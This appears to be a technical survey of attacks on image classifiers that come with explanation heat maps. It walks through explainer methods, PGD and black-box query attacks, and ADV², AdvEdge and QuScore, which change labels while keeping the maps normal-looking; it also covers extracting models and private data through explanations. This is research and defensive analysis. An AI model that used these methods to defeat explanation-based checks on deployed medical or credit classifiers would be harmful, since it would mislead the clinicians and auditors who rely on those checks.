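# Black-box query attacks on interpretable deep learning systems: how explanation interfaces can be exploited

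## What an explaining classifier returns and what an outside attacker can see

An interpretable deep learning system (IDLS) combines a neural-network classifier with an explainer, which shows which parts of an input drove the prediction. For example, a skin clinic might send the system a photograph of a mole. The classifier returns a label, "malignant", and the explainer returns a heat map over the photograph, brightest where the pixels most influenced the prediction. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) notes that demand for such explanations has grown as commercial models have come to support decisions in medical diagnosis, employment and criminal justice.

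In a black-box query attack, the attacker has no copy of the system and can only send it inputs and read the replies. A system's attack surface is the set of inputs and outputs through which an attacker can act on it or learn about it. An explainer enlarges that surface by adding a second output that the attacker can falsify or learn from. How much this matters in practice is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because many experiments change several things at once.

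The notation comes from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018). A classifier $f$ assigns an input $x$ to one of a fixed list of classes, $f(x) = c$. An explainer $g$ takes $x$ and $f$ and produces an attribution map $m = g(x; f)$, an array whose entry $m[i]$ scores the importance of the $i$-th feature of $x$ (for an image, usually a pixel). The explanation interface is the part of a deployed service that returns $m$, or another explanation, to whoever sent the query.

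### Six kinds of explanation

The oldest of the maps used here is the gradient map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If a class score were a plain weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$:

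$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} |w_{ij,\text{colour}}|$$

One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues also interpret the derivative as showing which pixels need the least change to affect the score the most. They wanted to use it to locate objects, but these are also roughly the pixels an attacker is looking for.

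Class activation mapping (CAM), from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, works from the last convolutional layer. Each unit $k$ in that layer produces a small grid of activations $f_k(x,y)$, recording where in the image its preferred pattern appears. The network adds up each grid and multiplies the total by a weight $w_k^c$ to get the score for class $c$. Doing the weighting before the adding gives the map:

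$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

The cells of $M_c$ sum to the class score, so each cell is its location's contribution to that score. The maps are coarse (14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Zhou and colleagues adapted), and the explainer stretches them to the size of the image.

Plain gradients have a flaw, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, expose with a one-variable network. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x, 0)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output climbs from 0 to 1, yet at $x=2$ the function is flat, so the gradient there gives the only feature an importance of zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$ (for images, a black picture) and accumulates gradients along the straight line to the input:

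$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example the slope is 1 over half the path and 0 over the rest, so the integral is one half and the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full change in output. The attributions always add up to this change, $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

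All three methods need the inside of the network. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only its outputs. For an image, LIME cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them, records the classifier's score for each altered copy $z$, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

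Here $z'$ is the list of patches left visible, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. When $g$ is linear, its coefficients are the explanation, one number per patch. Anyone who can query a classifier for scores can run LIME on it without the owner's cooperation.

SHAP values share out a prediction by a rule from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write $v(S)$ for the expected prediction when only the features in a set $S$ are known. The value of feature $i$ is the average change in $v$ when $i$ joins, over all the sets it could join:

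$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. The exact sum is impractical for more than a few features, so software approximates it, in one version by a weighted regression much like LIME's that again needs only queries. For a linear model with independent features the formula collapses to $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$. Suppose a credit model gives income a weight of 0.5 per thousand pounds, the average income is 30,000 and an applicant's SHAP value for income is 5. Whoever knows the first two numbers can work out that the applicant earns 40,000.

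A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision ("with an income of 45,000 you would have got the loan"). *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) finds one by holding the model fixed and searching over inputs:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term pulls the prediction towards the desired outcome $y'$, and $d$ keeps $x'$ close to the original. The suggested distance divides each feature's change by how much that feature normally varies, then sums the results, which favours answers that alter few features.

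Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the attribution methods, that every map depends on choices its reader rarely sees, such as the baseline or the way of blanking out a feature. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An image's map may well look ordinary under one explainer and odd under another.

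### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a definition, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, supply it by fixing in advance a set of allowed perturbations. Usually the set is a box around the original image $x_\circ$ in which no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$:

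$$\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_\circ) = \{x : \|x - x_\circ\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

With $\varepsilon = 8$ on the usual 0 to 255 scale, a pixel of brightness 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the picture looks the same to a person.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches that box. If the attacker wants the class $c_t$, the loss $\ell$ measures how far the current prediction is from $c_t$, and each round takes the form

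$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_\circ)}\Bigl(x^{(i)} - \alpha\,\text{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_x \ell(f(x^{(i)}), c_t)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel to lower the loss. The attacker keeps only its sign, moves every pixel by the small step $\alpha$, and applies the projection $\Pi$, which pulls back any pixel that has left the box. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and they based their case for PGD as a general test of robustness on this.

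This formula is closely related to the gradient map. With the common loss $\ell = -\log f_{c_t}(x)$, where $f_{c_t}$ is the probability of the target class, the sign of the loss gradient is the reverse of the sign of $\partial f_{c_t}/\partial x$. A gradient explainer for the target class therefore computes what an attacker needs for a PGD step, before it takes absolute values. An attacker who only wants to change the current label can use the explanation for that label and step in the opposite direction. Taking absolute values hides the direction of the step but still shows which pixels matter.

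Counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples even more closely. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* calls the smallest change to an image that alters its class "a counterfactual by a different name". But adversarial perturbations tend to spread tiny changes over many pixels and produce images slightly outside the range of real ones, whereas an applicant refused a loan needs a short list of changes that could actually happen.

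### What the word "black-box" leaves out

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute every gradient in the formulas above, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. In the usual black-box setting, described by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Query Provenance Analysis*, the model runs as an online service, and the attacker doesn't know its training data or architecture but can switch between user accounts at almost no cost.

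Services differ in what they return. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label, while a score-based attack uses the probabilities of all the classes. In both cases the attacker has to make up for not having the gradient. In the typical procedure that Li and colleagues outline, the attacker adds many random noise patterns to the current image, records how the output changes with each, and averages the responses to estimate the gradient. The attacker then moves the image a step in that direction. Some algorithms next use binary search to move the result back towards the original image until it is close to the decision boundary, and the cycle repeats.

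The standard measure of an attack's efficiency is its query count, the number of requests the attacker sends before the attack succeeds. Li and colleagues give a range of hundreds to thousands. SC Media, a security trade publication, reports that fewer than 1,000 can be enough, so caps on query volume offer weak protection.

Other attackers barely query the target. They prepare the adversarial example on their own source model and send it to the target, hoping it works there too. The tendency of adversarial examples to carry over between models is called transferability, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) catalogues the methods for increasing it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists black-box evasion and transferability under separate headings in its taxonomy of attacks.

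An attacker's level of access to a model makes a measurable difference. The networks that Mądry and colleagues hardened against PGD were 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on small colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tested. Under black-box and transfer attacks, the same networks were more than 95% accurate on the digits and more than 64% accurate on the photographs.

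An IDLS adds one more setting, in which the service returns scores and an explanation. The label "black-box" can mislead here, because hiding a model's parameters guarantees very little by itself. Milli and colleagues study a service that hides its parameters but returns the exact gradient of its output for any input. If the model is linear, $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$, the gradient is $w$ at every point, so a single query reveals the entire model. Recovering the same weights from scores would take one query per feature, or 784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The results for real networks belong with the other work on copying models.

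Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), found the term "black-box" used just as loosely across 25 studies of privacy attacks that use explanations. Papers applied it to services that return a bare label, a prediction with a counterfactual, or full gradients. Oksuz and colleagues propose that researchers instead state six things: the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the model, what the prediction output contains, how the attacker obtains an explanation, what other data the attacker has, and how many queries the attacker may send. They also ask researchers to specify who sends the query, whose record it concerns and who the attacker is, since these may be three different people.

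### Attacks on explanations and attacks through them

Attackers can fake an explanation (an attack on explanations) or use it as information to reach some other goal (an attack through explanations).

| | What the attacker wants | What the attacker reads |
|---|---|---|
| **On explanations** | A wrong label with a normal-looking map | Labels or scores, sometimes maps |
| | An unchanged label with a different map | Labels or scores, sometimes maps |
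| **Through explanations** | A wrong label for fewer queries or smaller changes | Maps showing which features matter |
| | A copy of the model (model extraction) | Gradients, counterfactuals, feature scores |
| | Private data about a person | Explanations of that person's record or of candidate records |

Whether a faked map counts as "normal-looking" or "different" depends on how similarity is measured. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which takes only the brightest part of each map and divides the area where the two parts overlap by the total area they cover together. Identical regions score 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0.

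*eXIAA* (2025) attacks a classifier's explanations under black-box access. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) instead uses explanations to attack the classifier, altering an image based on SHAP values until the classifier fails, although it assumes white-box access. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, describes such attacks under "offensive use" and notes that explanations show adversaries which features to perturb and make a deployed model easier to reconstruct. A single attack can both use and target explanations, as *eXIAA* does when it corrupts one image's explanation with a perturbation built from the explanation of a second image, taken from the runner-up class.

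A provider that manipulates its own model or explainer to mislead users or auditors is a different threat from an outside attacker, because it already owns the system. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) accordingly lists model manipulation separately from adversarial examples.

### How much an explanation adds, and where it comes from

A successful attack that uses explanations does not prove that the explanations helped. The fair comparison is with the same attacker deprived of them, which Oksuz and colleagues write as

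$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

$M$ is any measure on which higher means a better attack, $A$ the attack, $o$ the prediction output, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the attacker's other knowledge and $Q$ the query budget. The difference is the marginal gain from explanations, which few studies isolate. Oksuz and colleagues point to one privacy attack whose advantage came partly from explanations and partly from a new procedure for sending many queries, which also helped on its own. The formula also applies outside privacy, although their collection leaves out ordinary adversarial examples and attempts to fake explanations. For an attack that uses a heat map to pick pixels, $M$ can be the success rate at a fixed query count.

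Holding $Q$ fixed requires deciding what counts as a query. To answer one request for a LIME explanation, the server may run the classifier thousands of times (Ribeiro and colleagues report timings for 5,000 samples). An attacker who receives only scores would have to send a separate query for each of those runs. The explanation therefore looks efficient when $Q$ counts outside requests, but most of that advantage can disappear when it counts runs of the model. The right count depends on what the service limits or charges for.

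The formula also does not specify how the attacker obtained $e$, and Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five routes. In the simplest, the attacker sends a query and the target's explanation interface returns an explanation. An attacker can also derive an explanation without the interface, by running a query-only method like LIME against the target or by training a substitute model and explaining that. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, take a similar approach to object detectors. Their tool finds a minimal set of pixels sufficient for a detection and concentrates the perturbation there. In its most restricted mode, it uses only the position and label of a bounding box. Disabling the explanation interface would not affect the tool.

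An attacker can also use a leaked explanation. The service produces it legitimately for one customer, the customer shares it or a thief takes it, and the attacker reads it to learn about that customer. Limits on the attacker's own queries do little to prevent this, because the explanation already exists. An attacker with privileged access can use quantities normally available only during training or debugging, such as the influence of each training record on the model. Some organisations also publish a global explainer, a simple model that imitates the complicated one across all inputs, and controls on individual queries don't apply to it once it is published.

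An outsider who can only send queries can request explanations if the service offers them, or try to derive them. How the outsider derives them depends on the explainer. LIME and the regression form of SHAP work from the model's scores, so the outsider can run them directly on the target. Gradient maps, CAM and integrated gradients require the network's internals. If the service doesn't return these explanations, the outsider must compute them on a source model, and they may not resemble the target's.

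### Why people expected explanations to help

Explanations are meant to act as a safeguard by letting a person judge the model's reasoning. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so a doctor can judge whether the reasoning makes sense. They also tested a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and scored 94% on held-out data. LIME revealed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which would give a reader reason to distrust the model despite its accuracy. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

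Attribution maps can also help people notice attacks. An ordinary adversarial image changes the label, but its attribution map tends to differ visibly from the original image's map. Zhang and colleagues show examples, using CAM on a standard image classifier, where the difference is easy to spot. A clinician who saw the label "benign" with a map highlighting a patch of healthy skin would have reason to look again.

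This protection works only if somebody looks at the map, which may not happen in a fully automated service, and if the attacker cares only about the label. The PGD loss above has no term for the map, so an ordinary attack doesn't control how the map changes. But the map $m = g(x; f)$ depends on the input, just as the label does, so an attacker who chooses the input can try to control both. Zhang and colleagues tested the protection by adding a map term to the loss in ADV², an attack with full access to both the classifier and the explainer.

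## Fooling the classifier and its explainer together, with full access

The map term that Zhang and colleagues add to the PGD loss in ADV² measures the gap between the current attribution map and a map $m_t$ of the attacker's choosing. The attack searches the usual box around the original image for the lowest combined loss:

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_\circ)}\ \Bigl[-\log f_{c_t}(x) + \lambda\,\|g(x;f) - m_t\|_2^2\Bigr]$$

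The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second is a weight $\lambda$ times the explanation loss, which is the squared distance between the two maps. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed sets $m_t$ to the map of the unaltered image, so that the label changes but the heat map stays the same.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much confidence the attacker will give up for a better map. Suppose $\lambda = 0.02$ and the search has two candidate images. The classifier gives the wanted class a probability of 0.99 on the first image, but the image's map lies at squared distance 50 from $m_t$. On the second, the probability is only 0.90, but the squared distance is 5. Their losses are about 1.01 and 0.21, so ADV² favors the second image, while plain PGD would favor the first.

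The perturbation limit is $\varepsilon = 0.031$ on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Optimizing the full loss from the start was often inefficient, so Zhang and colleagues first ran a fixed number of ordinary PGD steps (400, for example) and then added the map term.

The attack needs full access because every step uses the gradient of the map with respect to the pixels, and computing it requires the parameters of both the classifier and the explainer. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by citing earlier work in which attackers trained a copy of a classifier from its outputs. Many explainers derive directly from the classifier, so an attacker with such a copy could also build a substitute explainer. They left this black-box attack to future work.

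### Adapting the attack to four explainers

How hard it is to compute the map's gradient depends on how the explainer makes the map. CAM's map is a weighted sum of activations in the last convolutional layer, so its gradient is easy to compute with ordinary backpropagation, and the PGD step works unchanged.

GRAD, the plain gradient map, causes trouble for an attacker because the map is already a derivative, $m = |\partial f_c/\partial x|$. Its gradient therefore consists of second derivatives, which carry almost no information in most image classifiers. These networks use the ReLU function, $\max(z, 0)$, whose slope is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$, so the class scores are piecewise linear. Moving a pixel within one linear piece changes the score but not its gradient. (The softmax step that turns scores into probabilities adds some curvature, but within a piece it can only recombine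 the same fixed gradients.) The attacker therefore can't use the map's gradient to work out how to move the pixels to improve the map.

Zhang and colleagues get round this by replacing the slope of ReLU during backpropagation with a smoothed version:

$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z < 0 \\ z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant such as $10^{-4}$. At $z = 0.1$ the true slope is 1 and completely flat, while $h$ is 0.995 and still climbing at a rate of about 0.1. The two halves of the formula don't meet at zero, but both have a positive slope everywhere, and this gives the search a direction. In their tests $h$ worked much better against GRAD than either the original slope or the more familiar sigmoid curve.

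RTS (real-time image saliency) is a separate neural network trained to predict a saliency map in one pass. Its encoder extracts features from the image, and a second network turns them into the map. Attacking the final map alone often failed because the encoder strongly influences it, so Zhang and colleagues added a loss term that pulls the encoder's output towards the one associated with the target class.

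MASK produces its map by searching for a small part of the image whose replacement with noise makes the class probability collapse. The map is the end point of an optimisation, so the attacker has no formula to differentiate. ADV² therefore alternates between taking a few steps of MASK's search to update an estimate of the map and changing the image, taking into account where the next steps of that search would take the map. Because the estimate drifts from the true map, the attack runs MASK in full every 50 rounds and replaces the estimate with the result.

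### What the 2018 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, two leading image classifiers of the time. The classifiers were about 77% and 78% accurate, respectively, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each classifier, they selected 1,000 photographs that it labelled correctly and tried to make it assign each one to a randomly chosen wrong class.

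The attack changed the label of every image when the explainer was GRAD, CAM or RTS. With MASK, it succeeded on 98% of images for ResNet and 96% for DenseNet. The classifiers gave the wrong class an average probability of at least 0.98, so preserving the map barely weakened the attack.

ADV² preserved the maps to different degrees across the four explainers. On ResNet, the original and altered MASK maps had an IoU of 0.21 under plain PGD and 0.65 under ADV². For RTS, the IoU rose from 0.29 to 0.93. If the two highlighted regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.21 means they share about a third of their area, and 0.65 means almost four fifths. GRAD and CAM were also above 0.5, with GRAD the lowest of the four. Zhang and colleagues count a map as plausible above 0.5, a cut-off taken from object detection, where it is used to decide whether a predicted region counts as a hit. This cut-off has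 no established connection to what a person would notice in a heat map.

They also attacked a skin-lesion classifier from a 2018 competition, which sorted photographs into seven diseases with a weighted accuracy of 82%. The IoU exceeded 0.62 for all four explainers. A dermatologist using the heat map to catch a wrong label would have seen roughly the same map as for the correct label.

Preserving the explanation map did not hide these images from detectors that don't use it. Feature squeezing, for instance, smooths or coarsens an image and checks whether the prediction changes. With local smoothing, it caught 97% of plain PGD images and 99% of the ADV² images built against MASK or RTS. An attacker who knew about the detector could add a loss term to evade it, which cut detection to 17% for MASK and 3% for RTS while barely changing the IoU scores (0.61 and 0.94).

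These old results on old classifiers are now mostly of historical value. They showed that a tampered image can still produce a normal-looking map, and later attackers with less access reused the two-part loss.

### The prediction-interpretation gap

The attack changes the classifier's decision but leaves the explanation unchanged. It is a little surprising that this works so well, since one would expect the explanation to change with the decision. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a prediction-interpretation gap, meaning that the explainer describes only part of what the classifier does, so an attacker can manipulate the two separately.

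To test the idea, they used target maps unrelated to the image. For each photograph, they drew a rectangle or circle at a random place and angle, set the map to 1 inside it and 0 outside, picked a random wrong class, and ran ADV² on ResNet to produce both. The label changed in 99 to 100% of cases. With CAM, the final map differed from the random patch by an average of 0.04 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) and from the original map by 0.50. RTS gave 0.07 and 0.49, and MASK 0.15 and 0.42. The result was much less clear for GRAD, at 0.10 and 0.16. In another version, the target was the map of a photograph from a third class, so that an image received one class's label and another's explanation. The label changed every time.

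An attacker can therefore change the label and the map independently, even within a small box around an image. The explainers can still describe the classifier correctly when this happens. The cells of a CAM map add up to the class score, so if ADV² produces a CAM map over a random patch, the perturbation has put evidence for the wrong class at those positions in the last layer. A GRAD map is likewise the true gradient at the altered image. These maps can still mislead a reader who assumes that a sensible-looking map comes with a sensible label. A map shows where the evidence is but not which class it supports, so a heat map centred on a mole fits "benign" as well as it fits "malignant".

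The misalignment criticism applies more to RTS. After training, RTS produces its map without using the classifier, so little connects the map to how the classifier processes a new image. This may partly explain why ADV² preserved RTS maps best.

### Low transfer between explainers

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gap exists because each explainer captures a single aspect of the network, such as gradients for GRAD, internal activations for CAM, and the effect of covering parts of the image for MASK. If so, an image optimised to preserve one explainer's map should disturb the others. They tested this on ResNet by taking images optimised against one explainer and computing all four maps. The table gives the average distance per pixel from the original image's map, so lower numbers mean the attack is better hidden.

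| Map viewed | Image built against GRAD | Against CAM | Against MASK | Against RTS | Against none (plain PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

An adversarial image that keeps one explainer's map close to the original usually doesn't do the same for other explainers. An image built against GRAD moves the CAM map by 0.24, about as far as plain PGD does, and images built against MASK disturb the RTS map far more than plain PGD does. CAM is a partial exception, since images built against it leave the MASK and RTS maps noticeably closer to the originals than plain PGD would. These results cover transfer between explainers on the same classifier. A black-box attacker also has to consider whether the image fools a different classifier.

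Given this result, showing users several kinds of map at once may help defend against the attack, although an attacker with full access can respond by adding every explainer to the loss. Zhang and colleagues also propose training explainers on ADV² images.

### What a bound for integrated gradients can promise

ADV² fooled GRAD less well than it fooled the other explainers. Zhang and colleagues say this is probably because the attack uses gradients to change the prediction and can't easily do so while leaving the gradients intact. They support this with a bound for integrated gradients, under which the rise in the wrong class's probability can't exceed the total change in the map.

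Their proof takes a shortcut. Instead of comparing the two maps a user would see, it computes a single map for the altered image with the original image as the baseline. The bound also holds for the real maps, though, and the argument is short. Integrated gradients add up to the change in output from the baseline $\bar{x}$, so the original map $m_\circ$ sums to $f(x_\circ) - f(\bar{x})$ and the altered map $m_*$ sums to $f(x_*) - f(\bar{x})$. Subtracting one from the other removes the baseline term, and a sum can't be larger than the sum of its absolute values:

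$$\|m_* - m_\circ\|_1 \ \ge\ \Bigl|\sum_i \bigl(m_*[i] - m_\circ[i]\bigr)\Bigr| \ =\ |f(x_*) - f(x_\circ)|$$

If an attacker raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the attributions must change by at least 0.8 in total. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the required change averages only about 0.000005 per value. Zhang and colleagues accept that the constraint may be too loose to stop an attack.

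Even this bound holds only if both maps explain the same output, use the same baseline and reach the user without rescaling. A service that explains whichever class it predicts violates the first condition. Suppose the model gives "malignant" a probability of 0.9 before the attack and "benign" a probability of 0.9 after it, and gives the two classes equal probability on the black baseline image. Both maps then sum to the same total, so the bound does not require them to differ.

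Rescaling also gets around the bound. In the earlier example, where the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the original attributions sum to 0.1 and the altered ones to 0.9 if the baseline scores 0. Multiplying every original attribution by nine would satisfy the bound, but a display that colours each map relative to its own maximum would show two identical pictures.

The bound also has little bearing on GRAD itself. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to other gradient-based explainers because they consider them fundamentally equivalent, but the proof depends on attributions adding up to the change in output, and plain gradients don't. GRAD's lower IoU scores are real, but they still lack a proof that explains them.

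### Why gradient maps move so easily

The bound sets a minimum on how far a map must move when the output changes. It sets no maximum, and Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how far a map can go when the output hardly changes at all. They ran something like the reverse of ADV², lowering

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

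where, in their notation, $h$ is the explanation map, $h^t$ the map they wanted and $g$ the network's output. In one example, a photograph of a dog keeps its label and acquires the explanation map of a cat.

They tested six explanation methods, including integrated gradients, on a standard ImageNet classifier, using 100 randomly selected images for each method. Every image kept its label, the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth, and the new maps closely resembled the chosen targets. They had the same problem with ReLU and solved it similarly, replacing it during the search with softplus, $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, a smooth function that gets closer to ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They then checked the finished images on the original network.

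Their explanation for this is geometric. All the images that receive the same score for a class form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. The more sharply the surface bends, the more a short move along it turns the gradient, and the map changes with it. In two dimensions, where the surface is a curve, moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 10 turns the perpendicular by about half a degree, whereas the same movement along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by 57 degrees.

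For softplus networks Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a limit on the change in the gradient $n$, scaled to length one, between two nearby points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface:

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \ \le\ |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \ \le\ \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d_g$ is the distance measured along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes that the gradient never gets too close to zero. If the surface is so folded that two nearly identical images are far apart along it, the theorem allows their maps to differ a great deal.

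A ReLU network is the extreme case. Its surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. The gradient is constant within each piece, so an attacker has no direction to follow when trying to change the explanation map. The map is still fragile because it changes abruptly when the input crosses a kink. Smoothing the network spreads each kink over a wider area, which gives the attacker a direction to follow before reaching it.

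The inequality proves only that low curvature keeps maps stable, not that attackers exploit high curvature. Better evidence for the second claim comes from an experiment in which Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original explanations by recomputing the maps of manipulated images with a small $\beta$.

ADV² is a harder attack because it must leave the surface to change the label, but its procedure fits this picture. Ordinary PGD steps first move the image into the wrong class, and later steps repair the map while keeping the prediction. Against MASK, the attack enforces this explicitly by limiting each map step so that the wrong class's probability stays above a threshold.

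*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) presents a related theorem about people who can alter the model itself. It assumes that real data fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible inputs. A function defined on that sheet can extend to the whole space with any chosen slopes in the directions that lead off the sheet. An outside attacker can't choose those slopes, but the theorem helps explain why correct predictions on real images constrain a gradient map so little.

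### AdvEdge: hiding the perturbation in the edges

ADV² may alter any pixel in the image. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, in *AdvEdge*, keep its loss and restrict where the changes go. Their reasons appear in a later journal article, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023), in *Hardening Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*: classifiers are sensitive to edges, and people notice changes along an outline less readily than changes in a smooth area such as a clear sky. The update multiplies each pixel's step by an edge weight:

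$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_\circ)}\Bigl(x^{(i)} - E(x_\circ) \otimes \alpha\,\text{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_x \ell_{\text{adv}}(x^{(i)})\bigr)\Bigr)$$

$\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is the two-part loss of ADV², $\otimes$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $E(x_\circ)$ comes from the Sobel filter, a standard measure of how abruptly brightness changes at each point. Pixels in a smooth area hardly change. A variant called AdvEdge+ turns the weights into a binary mask with a threshold of 0.1, so pixels on an edge take the full step and the others stay fixed.

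As described, the attack changes only edges inside the region that the attribution map highlights. But $E$ in the formula depends only on the image, so edges in the background are treated the same as edges on the main object. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) later adds this restriction to the formula by replacing $E$ with $N_w = d \cap m$, the overlap between the edge image $d$ and the attribution map $m$.

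On ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, Abdukhamidov and colleagues report a 100% success rate for ADV² and both of their own attacks. They found that their attacks needed less noise than ADV² and left the maps closer to the originals. The journal article adds two more networks and two other ways of perturbing an image. Their attacks still needed less noise when using PGD or a method that minimises the size of the perturbation directly, but with a method that shifts pixels sideways, keeping to the edges took more noise than ADV² did.

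The ADV² baseline in these comparisons looks weak. Zhang and colleagues measured an average confidence of at least 98% in the wrong class, but when Abdukhamidov and colleagues reran the attack on ResNet, they got 57% for CAM and 54% for MASK. They attribute the mismatch to differences in the dataset and models, although both groups used the same two architectures. They also list 300 iterations for their attack, compared with 800 to 1,200 in the original settings, which may explain part of the gap.

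A similar problem affects the claim in *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2022) that AdvEdge transfers between explainers significantly better than ADV². With PGD on ResNet, images built against GRAD moved the CAM map by 0.246 under ADV² and 0.241 under AdvEdge. Most of the other differences are about as small. The largest gain in that set of results, from 0.099 to 0.069, is for AdvEdge+ images built against MASK and viewed through RTS.

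More worrying, images built against MASK moved the MASK map by 0.545 under ADV² and 0.529 under AdvEdge, while images built against CAM moved it by 0.523. Optimising against MASK therefore brought no visible benefit on MASK, where Zhang and colleagues had reported a distance of 0.09. Different ways of scaling the maps could explain part of this. The comparison also includes no plain PGD attack, so we can't tell whether the disguise carried over or never worked.

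AdvEdge still needs a classifier and an explainer whose gradients the attacker can compute. An attacker without access to the target's gradients can use a source model instead. QuScore, the black-box attack from the same group, does this when it uses AdvEdge to make its starting images.

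## The genetic-algorithm attack, step by step

QuScore attacks a classifier and its explainer using only class scores from the target. The attacker first runs AdvEdge on a source model to get five adversarial images. A genetic algorithm then mixes these images, using the target's scores to decide which mixtures to keep. Abdukhamidov and colleagues described the method in a 2023 preprint. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues published the journal version, *Stealthy Query-Efficient Opaque Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning*, in 2025.

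### From GenAttack to QuScore

A genetic algorithm keeps a set of candidate solutions, called the population, and scores each with a fitness function. It makes new candidates by mixing the values of two parents (crossover) and changing a few values at random (mutation). Selection depends only on which candidates score better, so the algorithm works without gradients. This saves many queries, because the most direct way to estimate a gradient takes two queries per input value, or 536,406 queries for a single step against Inception-v3, a standard image classifier.

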